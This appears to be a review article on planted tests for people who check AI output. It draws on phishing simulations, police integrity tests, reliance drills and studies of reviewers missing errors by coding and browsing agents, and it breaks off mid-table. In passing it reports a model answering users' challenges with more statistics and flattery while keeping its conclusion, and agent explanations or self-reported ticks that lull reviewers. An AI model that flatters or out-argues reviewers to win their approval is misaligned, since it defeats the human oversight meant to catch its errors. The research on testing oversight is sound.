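# Planted tests for people who review AI output, with the evidence from phishing simulations, police integrity tests and mystery shopping

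## What planted tests are and what they can be used for

A planted test is an unannounced exercise in which an organisation puts a fake bad item, or an actor, into someone's normal work to see how they respond. Suppose an insurance company uses an AI system to summarise claims and employs a reviewer, a person who checks AI output before it takes effect. The reviewer approves about 200 summaries a day. Before one summary reaches the queue, a manager changes the date of the accident so that it falls outside the period of cover. The manager records a catch if the reviewer flags the altered summary and a miss if the reviewer approves it. After a miss, the manager stops the summary before anyone acts on it.

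Planted tests were used long before they were applied to AI. Companies send their own staff fake scam emails, police forces stage temptations to corruption, and retailers hire inspectors who pose as customers. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposed a version for people who use AI, called a "reliance drill", in which someone deliberately makes the system's output worse to see whether its user notices. The dispute over all these programmes is whether they make people better at catching what is wrong, or mainly tire them and reduce their trust.

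The form of a planted item depends on what the reviewer checks. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives the example of an AI system that rates job applicants from video. The people who oversee it applicant by applicant look for transcription errors, poor sound, and accents or dialects that may distort the rating. A planted item for them might be an interview with a garbled transcript and a confident score.

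### How the three older practices work

In a phishing simulation, an organisation sends its employees imitation scam emails and records what they do. Ho, Mirian and colleagues describe a typical set-up at UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. About once a month, each employee received a fake email built around one of ten lures (stories meant to make someone click). Clicking the link counted as failing. For most staff, the link opened a page explaining that the email was a simulation and how to spot the next one, a method known as embedded training. A randomly chosen control group saw only an ordinary "404" error page.

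A police integrity test gives an officer an opportunity to do wrong while others secretly watch. DCAF's *Police Integrity Testing* (2021), a brief from a Geneva centre on the governance of security forces, traces the practice to the Knapp Commission, which investigated corruption in the New York police in the early 1970s. A targeted test is aimed at an officer already under suspicion. In the brief's example, a complaint alleges that an officer steals from crime scenes, so investigators stage a burglary, leave valuables out and send that officer to deal with it. A random test can fall on any officer. For example, an actor stopped for speeding offers the traffic officer a bribe, and the watchers note whether the officer takes it and whether the officer reports it. Some tests involve no actor, only an abandoned car or a broken door. An officer fails by joining in the simulated corrupt act, according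 to U4's *The efficacy of undercover integrity testing in preventing corruption*, an overview by an anti-corruption research centre.

A mystery shopper is a paid inspector who behaves like a customer. Jones and Firth, in *Demystifying Mystery Shopping*, describe the procedure for Ipsos, a research company that sells the service. The company gives the shopper a profile, a scenario and a list of things to observe. The shopper then makes an ordinary enquiry or purchase, and the employee believes the customer is real. The questionnaire often runs to more than 30 items, most of them factual, such as how many minutes the shopper waited or whether anyone offered a demonstration. The answers produce a weighted score or, if the visit concerns a legal rule, a pass or fail.

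### Four purposes, and what would count as success

Organisations use planted tests to measure performance, to teach, to keep attention up and to deter misconduct, often with several of these aims at once. At American airports, for example, screeners work with threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of guns and explosives into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. The Transportation Security Administration's *Threat Image Projection* presents the software as a way to keep officers attentive, evaluate them individually and shape their training. Phishing simulations also serve several purposes. NIST (2023), the American standards institute, describes them as preparation for real attacks and says that the people who run them also use the results to assess their organisation's risk. CREST, a British centre for security research, says the results can also be the basis for repercussions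 against individuals who click.

When the purpose is measurement, a planted test succeeds if its result is accurate. If the insurance reviewer misses 40% of the bad summaries in ordinary work and 40% of the planted ones, the test has worked, even though the reviewer has done badly. Accuracy depends on careful design. NPSA's *Don't take the bait* (2017), a guide from the British authority for protective security, tells organisations to decide what they want to find out before they write any emails. To find out whether recent recruits are easier to fool, they should send the same email to recruits and long-serving staff over the same period. To find out whether an awareness campaign worked, they should send similar emails to the same people before and after it. They also have to choose whether to count clicks, passwords entered or reports to the security team. These measures can give different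 results, because someone who deletes the email without reporting it has not clicked but has not warned anybody either.

Teaching succeeds if people handle later items better because of the lesson. This is hard to show, since a click rate that falls from one month to the next may only mean that the second email was easier to recognise. The control group at UC San Diego Health helps separate the two explanations, because it faced the same range of lures as the group that was taught but had no lessons.

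Planted items might also help by making bad items less rare. People tend to miss a larger share of bad items when they are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Planting for this purpose succeeds if the reviewer catches more of the real bad items while it goes on, even if nobody learns anything lasting. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments designed on this principle. In the first experiment, students looked for a letter T among Ls on 250 screens, a tenth of which contained one. For some students, one block also had 50 planted screens scattered through it, each with a T and with feedback after the answer. The researchers then discarded the planted screens and compared performance on the other 250.

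Deterrence succeeds if there is less misconduct in ordinary work, when nobody is testing. U4 explains that this is the main purpose of random integrity tests, and DCAF says the hope is that officers will treat every assignment as though it were a test. The number of people who fail is a poor measure of deterrence, because a police force would record no failures if its tests had deterred everyone from misconduct or if they were so clumsy that every officer recognised them.

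The four purposes are hard to pursue together because they call for different designs. Deterrence depends on staff knowing that tests happen, while measurement depends on their behaving as they would on a day without one. A manager who gives a lesson after every miss changes the performance that the next test will measure. And if frequent planting keeps a reviewer alert, the catch rate will be higher during planting than it would be if the planting stopped. Threat image projection has this problem. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes it as using the same images to raise the share of bags that contain a threat, give screeners feedback they would otherwise lack, and measure their performance. An organisation can still combine purposes, but it should decide which one takes priority when they conflict.

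### Catches, misses, false alarms and correct passes

An item is either bad or sound, and the reviewer either flags it or passes it, so there are four possible outcomes. Flagging a bad item is a catch, and passing it is a miss. Flagging a sound item is a false alarm, and passing it is a correct pass. This scheme comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people make yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence.

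At 200 summaries a day, the insurance reviewer sees 1,000 in a five-day week. Suppose 20 of them are bad, 5 because the manager altered them and 15 because the AI got them wrong. The prevalence, or share of all items that are bad, is then 2%. The table shows three versions of that week, with invented numbers.

| Outcome | Ordinary week | Lower threshold | Better discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
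| Catches | 15 | 18 | 18 |
| Misses | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| False alarms | 49 | 147 | 49 |
| Correct passes | 931 | 833 | 931 |

In the ordinary week the reviewer catches 15 of the 20 bad summaries, a catch rate of 75%, and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 sound ones, a false alarm rate of 5%. These are respectable rates, yet more than three quarters of the reviewer's 64 flags are mistaken. Low prevalence alone causes this, because even a small error rate among so many sound summaries produces far more false alarms than catches. A colleague who sees only the flags might well conclude that the reviewer is too quick to flag.

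In the second version, the reviewer has a lower threshold, meaning that it takes less suspicion for them to flag something. They catch three more bad summaries but raise 98 more false alarms. They object more readily but are no better at telling bad summaries from sound ones. This can still be a sensible trade. If each false alarm takes five minutes to clear up, the three extra catches take about a day of somebody's time. That is little time if each error would have led to a wrongly refused claim, but a lot if each was a misspelt street name.

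The third version shows an improvement in discrimination, which is how well someone tells bad items from sound ones, regardless of how readily they flag. If all 1,000 summaries were lined up by how suspicious they look to the reviewer, the sound ones would pile up towards one end and the bad ones towards the other, with some overlap in the middle. Discrimination is the distance between the two piles, usually measured as d-prime, and the threshold is the point on the line beyond which the reviewer flags everything. Moving the threshold reduces either misses or false alarms but increases the other, so both can fall only if the piles move further apart.

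The catch rate is 90% in both the second and third versions, so a manager who plants bad items and counts only how many the reviewer catches can't tell the two apart. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) makes this complaint about decades of laboratory research on vigilance, much of which recorded falling catch rates over a long watch and attributed them to failing attention. A catch rate can fall because discrimination has got worse, in which case false alarms rise, or because the threshold has gone up, in which case false alarms fall too. The false alarm rate therefore distinguishes the two explanations, unless it started close to zero and had no room to drop. Anyone who sees catches go up after announcing a new testing programme should check the false alarms before concluding that reviewers have become better at telling good items from bad.

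*Many phish in the 𝒞* describes the theory's successful use in modelling how people respond to phishing. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue for applying it to the people who oversee AI. They point out that if the reviewer's job is to spot unfair outputs, somebody has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can call a flag a catch or a false alarm. A planted error avoids part of this problem, since the person who made it knows what is wrong with it. But nobody can be sure that the other items are sound, so some of the reviewer's apparent false alarms will be real mistakes by the AI that nobody else had found.

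### Honesty, attention and compliance

An integrity test measures whether someone will choose to do wrong. The officer at the staged burglary knows that pocketing a watch is theft and only has to decide whether to take it. Phishing simulations and planted tests for people who review AI output instead measure whether someone will notice that something is wrong. A reviewer who passes the false accident date usually hasn't noticed the error, and so hasn't chosen to let it through.

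DCAF reports that outside reviewers examined 40 random integrity tests carried out in New York in 1996, and that in 15 of them the officers did not seem to notice the bait. Some never got out of the patrol car. Those 15 were worthless as tests of honesty, because nobody can resist a temptation they have not seen. They would have been useful as tests of people who review AI output, where failing to notice the planted item is what the test is meant to detect.

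The difference also affects blame. Integrity tests risk entrapment, which means inducing someone to commit an offence they would not otherwise have committed. When New South Wales moved to authorise such tests for its police, the explanatory note to NSW Parliament's *Police Legislation Further Amendment Bill 1996* stated that testers would not be acting unlawfully even if their acts could be construed as invitations to unlawful behaviour. Nobody invites people who review AI output to break the law. But *Phishing attacks*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says that no one can spot every phishing email, so punishing people for clicking on one that their employer sent "starts to resemble entrapment". This argument applies equally to reviewers, at least when the planted error is subtle.

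Evidence about deterrence in the police therefore applies only partly to reviewers. Fear of being caught can stop an officer from taking a bribe. It may also make a reviewer read more slowly, but it will not help them recognise an error if they lack the knowledge to do so.

Mystery shopping, by contrast, mostly tests whether an employee followed a procedure, though Jones and Firth date it to the 1940s, when companies wanted to catch fraud in the handling of cash. In a check on age-restricted sales, the shopper is usually between 18 and 24, old enough to buy alcohol legally in Britain, so the shop assistant fails by not asking for proof of age rather than by serving a child. Passing requires the habit of asking but no special skill at detection.

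A reviewer's miss can belong under any of these headings. The reviewer may have compared the summary with the claim form and overlooked the wrong date, or never opened the claim form even though the rules required it. Or the reviewer may have seen the wrong date and approved the summary anyway, because a flag means paperwork and there were 60 more summaries to finish that day. The manager's record shows the same miss in all three cases. A log of which documents the reviewer opened would identify the skipped procedure. To distinguish the other two cases, the manager would probably have to ask the reviewer, and someone who expects to be punished is unlikely to answer honestly.

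## What reviewers of AI output miss

Planted tests are worthwhile only if reviewers miss errors they could have caught. Ordinary work rarely shows how many they miss, because nobody knows about the errors that got through. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers knew where the errors were.

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its work without a proper look. Some had done so on purpose, because the task was unimportant. Others realised they had done so only when something went visibly wrong, such as the AI citing a nonexistent article. The interviewees described such lapses most readily in programming, so the researchers built an experiment around a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits program files by itself.

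In the experiment, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each worked through six short tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two of them. In another two, its code failed an automatic check, and a comment beside the failed check pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a "silent defect", which means it passed the check but broke a written requirement. Everyone had been told in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions and that a pass did not guarantee correct code.

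Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. After 34 of the 43 failures, the participant rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers then traced how far each attempt got.

| How far the participant got | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory check | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
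| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Most of the people who failed had therefore done some checking. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the defective code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants fixed this defect in 75% of attempts but the hardest one in only 8%, so the overall figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

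Reviewers can run code to test it, but the answers of an agent that browses the web are often harder to test. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such an agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. One task in the first study was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. The most common problem, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer.

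The next study used finished answers that the researchers had marked as right or wrong. Participants caught only about half of the wrong answers but accepted about nine in ten of the right ones, so they mainly erred by trusting too much. They caught 39% of the wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they had a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. However, each kind of summary was used with different tasks, so the flowchart tasks may simply have been harder.

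The researchers then built the checklist into a new interface and compared it with the old one. People found errors faster with the new interface, but their accuracy was only 77%, against 73% with the old one. That difference is negligible in such a small group. People who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 against 3.6 with the old one.

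### Approval fatigue

Some reviewers approve actions as well as finished work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to the requests. Users accepted 93% of them. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

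A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. If 98 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 98. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which is better evidence that they are paying attention, although they can also reject a plan because they have changed their minds about what they want.

The August post also reports what was in effect a planted test. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more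 others.

Some of that drop may come from who reaches the fiftieth request, since people who approve without reading probably get there sooner. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where they had no projects of their own to lose. Anthropic published the result in support of a product change that replaced most permission requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. It did not report how many harmless commands the testers refused. Still, these objections would have to explain a great deal, because 86% of people approved a command chosen for looking dangerous.

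The study also suggests that people are unlikely to catch what an automatic check misses. The automatic check let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers caught 6 of those.

Evidence from real use is consistent with this but weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Anthropic did not randomly assign users to the two modes, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

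Tired users can also turn off permission requests altogether, and a planted request cannot test someone who no longer receives them. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either used the mode that bypasses permission requests or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

### Five reasons for a miss

A reviewer can go wrong before deciding whether to approve an AI's answer, by not suspecting an error or not checking for one. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to the chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients and staff. It distinguishes between suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it and relying on it. Nearly every study it covers measured reliance, but few directly measured suspicion or checking. The insurance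 manager's record of misses also doesn't show whether reviewers suspected or checked the answers they wrongly approved, and planted tests can address only some of the causes of those misses.

**Lapsed attention** is the cause that planted tests are best suited to address. It often sets in when the AI performs well. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed examined the AI's work at first, then stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) connect this with automation bias, the habit of using a system's output as a substitute for looking and thinking, and note that it is especially likely when the system is reliable.

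In the programming experiment, a visible failure seemed to revive people's attention, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a failed check. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so the researchers treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, a planted error may sharpen attention for the next item but do little for later ones.

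**Missing expertise.** Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects in the same experiment, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise agents at work. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier. The developer had read every line and decided that they "looked legit". A planted error can reveal this lack of expertise to whoever assigns the work, but it does not teach the reviewer the language.

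Reviewers may miss defects because they have too little time. Participants who dealt successfully with a silent defect averaged 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who did not averaged 5.8. Part of the difference is probably time spent repairing the defect after finding it. Even so, the insurance reviewer who approves 200 summaries in an eight-hour day has an average of only 2.4 minutes for each.

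Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues about a similar pressure. Agents produce a lot of code, and asking for one correction can mean reviewing all of it again, because the agent may have changed something else. Most of these developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Afterwards, many took shortcuts, such as reading its plan instead of its code, treating passed tests as proof, or skimming for anything odd. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, and interviews cannot show how many errors they missed by reviewing this way.

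The insurance manager could use a planted test to compare catch rates at 200 summaries a day and at 100, then decide what workload is acceptable. Adding planted items without reducing the quota would make the problem worse, because the reviewer would have less time for each real summary.

**Reviewers miss errors when they have no evidence to check against.** A reviewer who sees the summary but not the claim form cannot know that the accident date is wrong, however careful they are. Participants in the web-browsing studies had long records of what the agent had done, but they also wanted to know what it had searched for and failed to find. Blanchard and colleagues report that people rely less on wrong answers when the answers come with sources, which make checking easier. An organisation should attach the claim form before it plants errors, because a test mostly measures luck when reviewers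 have no means of detecting the errors.

**Persuasive explanations.** When people in the second web-browsing study accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The later interface may have added to the problem by showing a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's own record listed as complete, even if that record was wrong. Blanchard and colleagues also found that explanations alone can make people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers.

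Questioning the AI does not always help reviewers catch its errors. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they challenged its recommendation, it produced more statistics in support. When they challenged it further, it apologized, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept the same conclusion. Walsh does not say how many consultants accepted a wrong answer as a result, and newer models may respond differently.

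A planted item could test for this weakness by including a fluent but false explanation. This would be a harder test than a mistake with no explanation, and a more realistic one for many jobs. It is an open question whether failing it would make a reviewer more resistant to the next explanation.

### Training people with a system that fails

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, a 2008 paper by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports an experiment on whether people check automation more carefully after it has failed them. Twenty-four engineering students, one of whom was later excluded, ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid normally raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could also inspect the readings themselves.

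The experimenters warned all the students that the aid might fail. For about half of them, the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenters made sure they knew about both. The others practised with an aid that worked perfectly.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then gave no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. When the aid missed another fault three faults later, the rates were 22% and 18%. A single failure during the test had apparently brought the warned group almost level with the trained one.

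The last fault set off an alarm, but the diagnosis that came with it was wrong. The training made no difference here, and 74% of all the students ordered the wrong repair. Most of them had missed at least one of the readings needed to check the diagnosis. About a fifth had looked at every relevant reading and followed the wrong advice anyway.

Bahner and colleagues also describe a 2006 experiment from the same research group in which the training failures were wrong diagnoses instead of missing alarms. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported nothing wrong. In both experiments, people became wary of the function that had failed and kept trusting the other one. This is reasonable, but it limits what a narrow set of planted errors can achieve. An insurance reviewer who keeps finding false dates may learn to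 check dates but still miss an injury left out of a summary. The researchers therefore recommend exposing trainees to failures of every main function.

The warned students' poor result fits later evidence about disclaimers. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study of medical students in which the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much they followed its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to go wrong looked more promising. So when a reviewer misses a planted error, explaining what kind of mistake it was is probably more useful than reminding them that AI is fallible.

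*Looks Fine to Me* suggests how this might work with current tools. Halfway through the experiment, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but more of their checks exposed the defect, and they were better at recognising it. One participant said an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. But every participant received the feedback, so practice alone might explain the improvement.

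Other research on automation gives reasons for both hope and caution. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that failures of an aid affected people more strongly than good experience with it. But *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That conclusion can be consistent with the fall from 80% to 18%, because training reduced one kind of error without eliminating it and had no effect on the other. The students also trained and took the test on the same day, so their results don't show whether the benefit would have lasted a month.

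### The legal reason to test

European law gives some organisations another reason to find out what their reviewers miss. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, detect anomalies and remain aware that they may rely too much on its output. Sterz and colleagues, who analysed the text shortly before its formal adoption, interpret "effectively" to mean that the oversight measures must at least be capable of reducing risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

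The Act asks for awareness of over-reliance, which is easier to achieve than good detection, and does not require anyone to plant errors. The students in the spacecraft experiment knew the aid could fail, but most of those who had only been told so missed its first failure. An organisation that wants to show its oversight works would therefore do better to measure catches and false alarms on known items than to record who attended a course on automation bias.

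These duties do not cover every reviewer. The system that rates job applicants from video would normally count as high-risk, because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. An ordinary coding agent usually would not count as high-risk.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety rules.

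## Choosing the purpose, and what phishing simulations teach

Most organisations that send their staff fake phishing emails hope to teach them something. Embedded training gives the lesson right after a mistake, on the theory that people learn best then. The insurance manager could do the same by showing reviewers, as soon as they approve an altered summary, the correct accident date and the line of the claim form where it appears. But lessons take time, so they are worthwhile only if failing one planted test makes people better at the next. Researchers have studied this with tens of thousands of employees who received fake emails during their ordinary work, and the best evidence is that the lessons help very little.

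### Why a falling click rate proves little

Many phishing simulation programmes look successful. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies in the same European group. During 2024 each employee received up to ten fake emails, and anyone who failed had to complete a short course before going back to work. In January, before the courses began, 8.5% of the emails succeeded, compared with an average of 4.2% in the last quarter.

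Some of that fall may be real learning, but every employee was in the programme, so nobody knows what would have happened without it. Other things were also changing. The lowest rate, 2.8%, came in August, when most of the staff were on holiday. New recruits made up less than a tenth of the workforce but about a quarter of the failures, so the rate moved with hiring. Some emails also fooled far more people than others. A fake notification from the project-management tool Jira fooled 36% of recipients, while a fake parcel notice from DHL fooled nobody.

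Ho and colleagues found a similar spread at UC San Diego Health, where 1.8% of recipients fell for an email about an Outlook password and 30.8% fell for one about a change in holiday policy. If a security manager sent the holiday email in January and the password email in June, the failure rate could drop by 94% even if no one had learned anything.

Organisations can reduce this problem by rating their emails first. The NIST Phish Scale rates an email by how many clues give it away and how closely its story fits the recipient's normal work. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, used it to sort 19 emails for an American financial technology firm. Click rates rose from 7.0% for easy emails to 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones. The scale is useful, but its three categories are broad, so June's email may still be harder or easier than January's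 even if both have the same rating.

Looking only at the people who failed is even more misleading. Suppose the insurance company has 100 reviewers. Twenty are always in a hurry and miss half of all planted errors, and eighty are careful and miss one in ten. In the first test 18 reviewers miss the error (10 hurried, 8 careful), and the manager gives them a lesson that has no effect. In the next test, which is just as hard, about 6 of those 18 miss the error, as do about 12 of the other 82, so the total is still about 18. The manager can truthfully report that two thirds of the reviewers who had the lesson did not repeat their mistake, and a critic can truthfully report that reviewers who had the lesson were more than twice as likely to miss the error as those who hadn't.

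Tóth and colleagues conclude that employees who received feedback were 70% less likely to repeat an unsafe action. They base this on the finding that about 70% of those who failed once did not fail again, which doesn't show that the feedback made the difference. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) report that 69% of the people who clicked once at a large company did not click again, even though half of the participants never got a lesson.

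Some of the early research in favour of training was better than this. Kumaraguru and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University devised embedded training in the 2000s and called it PhishGuru. Ho and colleagues, who review this work, report that people in role-playing experiments became better at recognising phishing after such training and remembered the material for at least several days. So people can learn from these lessons when they study them. The evidence from workplaces was weaker. An early field study by Kumaraguru's group and a later one by Hillman and colleagues both found that failure rates fell over time, but neither had a true control group. Siadati and colleagues analysed 19,000 employees who had received random selections from 26 emails, and concluded that training helped people to spot the persuasive ones. They had to estimate this effect with a statistical model because the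 company had not randomly chosen who would get the training.

### Trials with a control group

A randomised trial splits hurried and careful people roughly evenly between the groups, so any difference in failures comes from either the training or chance.

The largest long-running trial before San Diego's gave the most discouraging result. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, of ETH Zurich, worked with a company that sent eight fake emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. A random half of the employees were shown a page whenever they failed a test. It explained the mistake, pointed out the clues and offered a video and quizzes, but nobody had to read it. The other employees saw no such page when they failed.

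The half with the training page did worse. They clicked 3,593 times, against 3,087 in the other half, or roughly 6.1% and 5.2% of the emails they received. They also took more dangerous actions, such as typing in a password or enabling macros in an attached document (2,730 against 2,155). People saw the page only after failing once, so any effect should show up in repeated failures. It did, with 801 people in the training half clicking on at least two emails, compared with 647 in the other.

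The researchers used a questionnaire to look for an explanation. Of the respondents who remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% chose the statement that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have mistaken the lesson for a security system that had just stopped a real attack. This guess is plausible, but only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire, and the researchers did not show that those who felt safe clicked more.

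The San Diego trial was larger still and slightly favoured training. Its final data cover 19,789 employees, whom the hospital had randomly divided into a control group and four training groups. Two of the training groups got a page to read and two got an interactive exercise with questions. In each pair, one version gave general advice and the other discussed the email that had just fooled the employee. Over eight months, people in the training groups were 9.5% less likely to fail than people in the control group, a difference of 1.7 percentage points.

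No format was consistently the best. On the holiday email, 31.0% of the control group failed, and failure rates in the four training groups ranged from 29.9% to 32.0%. The gain was proportionally largest on an email about a compromised account, which 3.4% of the control group failed, compared with about 1% of the training groups. The trial may understate what a lesson can do. The error page may have made some people in the control group suspicious, and at any given time many people in the training groups had not yet failed a test and so had never seen a lesson. The 1.7 points are therefore the hospital's gain from running the programme, and the gain for each person who got a lesson may have been larger.

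Rozema and Davis instead tested training that came before the fake email. Of 12,511 employees, 6,023 watched videos and took a quiz, 6,026 did the same and then practised on sample emails, and a control group of 462 had no training until the study was over. Each employee then received one fake email within three months. In the control group, 9.8% clicked and 8.9% reported the email. In the two trained groups combined, 10.5% clicked and 9.7% reported it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

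This evidence is weaker than you would expect from the number of participants. The firm needed most of its staff to complete their compulsory training, so it allowed a control group of only 462 people. Chance alone could shift that group's click rate by nearly three points in either direction, so the trial could easily have missed an improvement as small as San Diego's.

It also contains a pattern not mentioned in its summary. Compared with the control group, trained employees seemed to click more on emails that were easy to spot as phishing and less on those that were hard to spot. Rozema and Davis count this as no effect, although its p-value of 0.014 is below the usual cut-off of 0.05. A real benefit against the hardest emails would matter a good deal, but only about 170 people in the control group can have received a hard email, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies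 on this result.

An earlier poster from the same project, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), shows why. It attributed a 37% increase in reporting to interactive training, and its abstract gives a sample of about 4,000 people. With three times as many people, the improvement shrank to one percentage point and was no longer significant.

Ho and colleagues mention another randomised experiment, in which Caputo and colleagues found no significant difference between trained and untrained staff over three rounds of fake emails. Of the four trials that compared training with no training, two found no detectable effect, one found a small benefit and one found harm. The results may differ because of the training pages, the emails or the staff. But if this kind of training had a large benefit, at least one of the four trials would probably have found it.

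### Why the lessons do so little

Few people read the training pages. In San Diego, more than half of all visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and between 37% and 51%, depending on the format, ended at once. In only 24% of cases, employees clicked the button to confirm they had finished. Ho and colleagues think the more likely reason is that staff see security as a distraction from their real work. Tiredness with the programme does not seem to be the reason, since people who had already seen a lesson finished the next one about as often as first-timers (24% and 23%).

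Embedded training also reaches few people at a time. About 10% of recipients fell for the median San Diego email, so the other nine in ten got no training that month. Many of them needed it, because 56% of the staff failed at least once over the eight months, including hundreds who avoided the first seven emails and fell for the eighth.

The trial's most encouraging result is that, among employees assigned to the interactive exercises, the minority who had completed at least one were 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who had completed none. That difference is about twice the average effect of the programme. But employees decided for themselves whether to finish an exercise, and those who did were probably more careful with email anyway.

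Ho and colleagues partly answer the objection that careful people both finish lessons and avoid phishing. If that explained why people who finished the exercises did better, those who finished the plain reading pages should have done better too, and they did not. This makes it more likely that the exercises helped. The comparison is not conclusive, because finishing a reading page took one click at the bottom, whereas finishing an exercise meant answering every question, and different people probably finish each. An organisation could test whether the exercise helps by randomly choosing some employees and giving them paid time to complete it.

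Making the lesson compulsory may not be enough. The hospital also required security training every year, and staff who had completed it in the past month failed about as often as staff who were overdue. Gordon and colleagues studied employees of another American health system who had to take training after failing at least five tests. These employees still failed more often than their colleagues after the training. That comparison is weak evidence about the training's effect, because people who had failed that many tests would probably do worse than average with or without it.

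### A reminder may do as much as a lesson

If people ignore the lesson and a few of them still improve, something else about the test may be helping. A failed phishing test can teach people something, but it can also remind them that phishing exists or make them worry about the consequences of failing again. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) reports the second ETH trial, which was designed to separate these effects.

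The researchers worked with a Swiss company that sent three fake emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks in 2021. The company randomly assigned them to nine groups of about 500, combining three training conditions with three incentive conditions. After a failure, employees got a training page immediately, a link to the same page the next morning, or no training. The company also promised some employees a box of chocolates for correctly reporting a phishing email. Others who failed got a warning the next morning, copied to their manager, that another failure would mean compulsory training. The rest had no incentive. Nobody told people in the control group, who had neither training nor an incentive, when they failed.

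The table covers employees who had fallen for at least one email, in the control group and the five groups with training or a warning but no chocolates. "Fell for" means they entered a username and password on the fake website.

| After a failure | Employees | Fell for two emails | Fell for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
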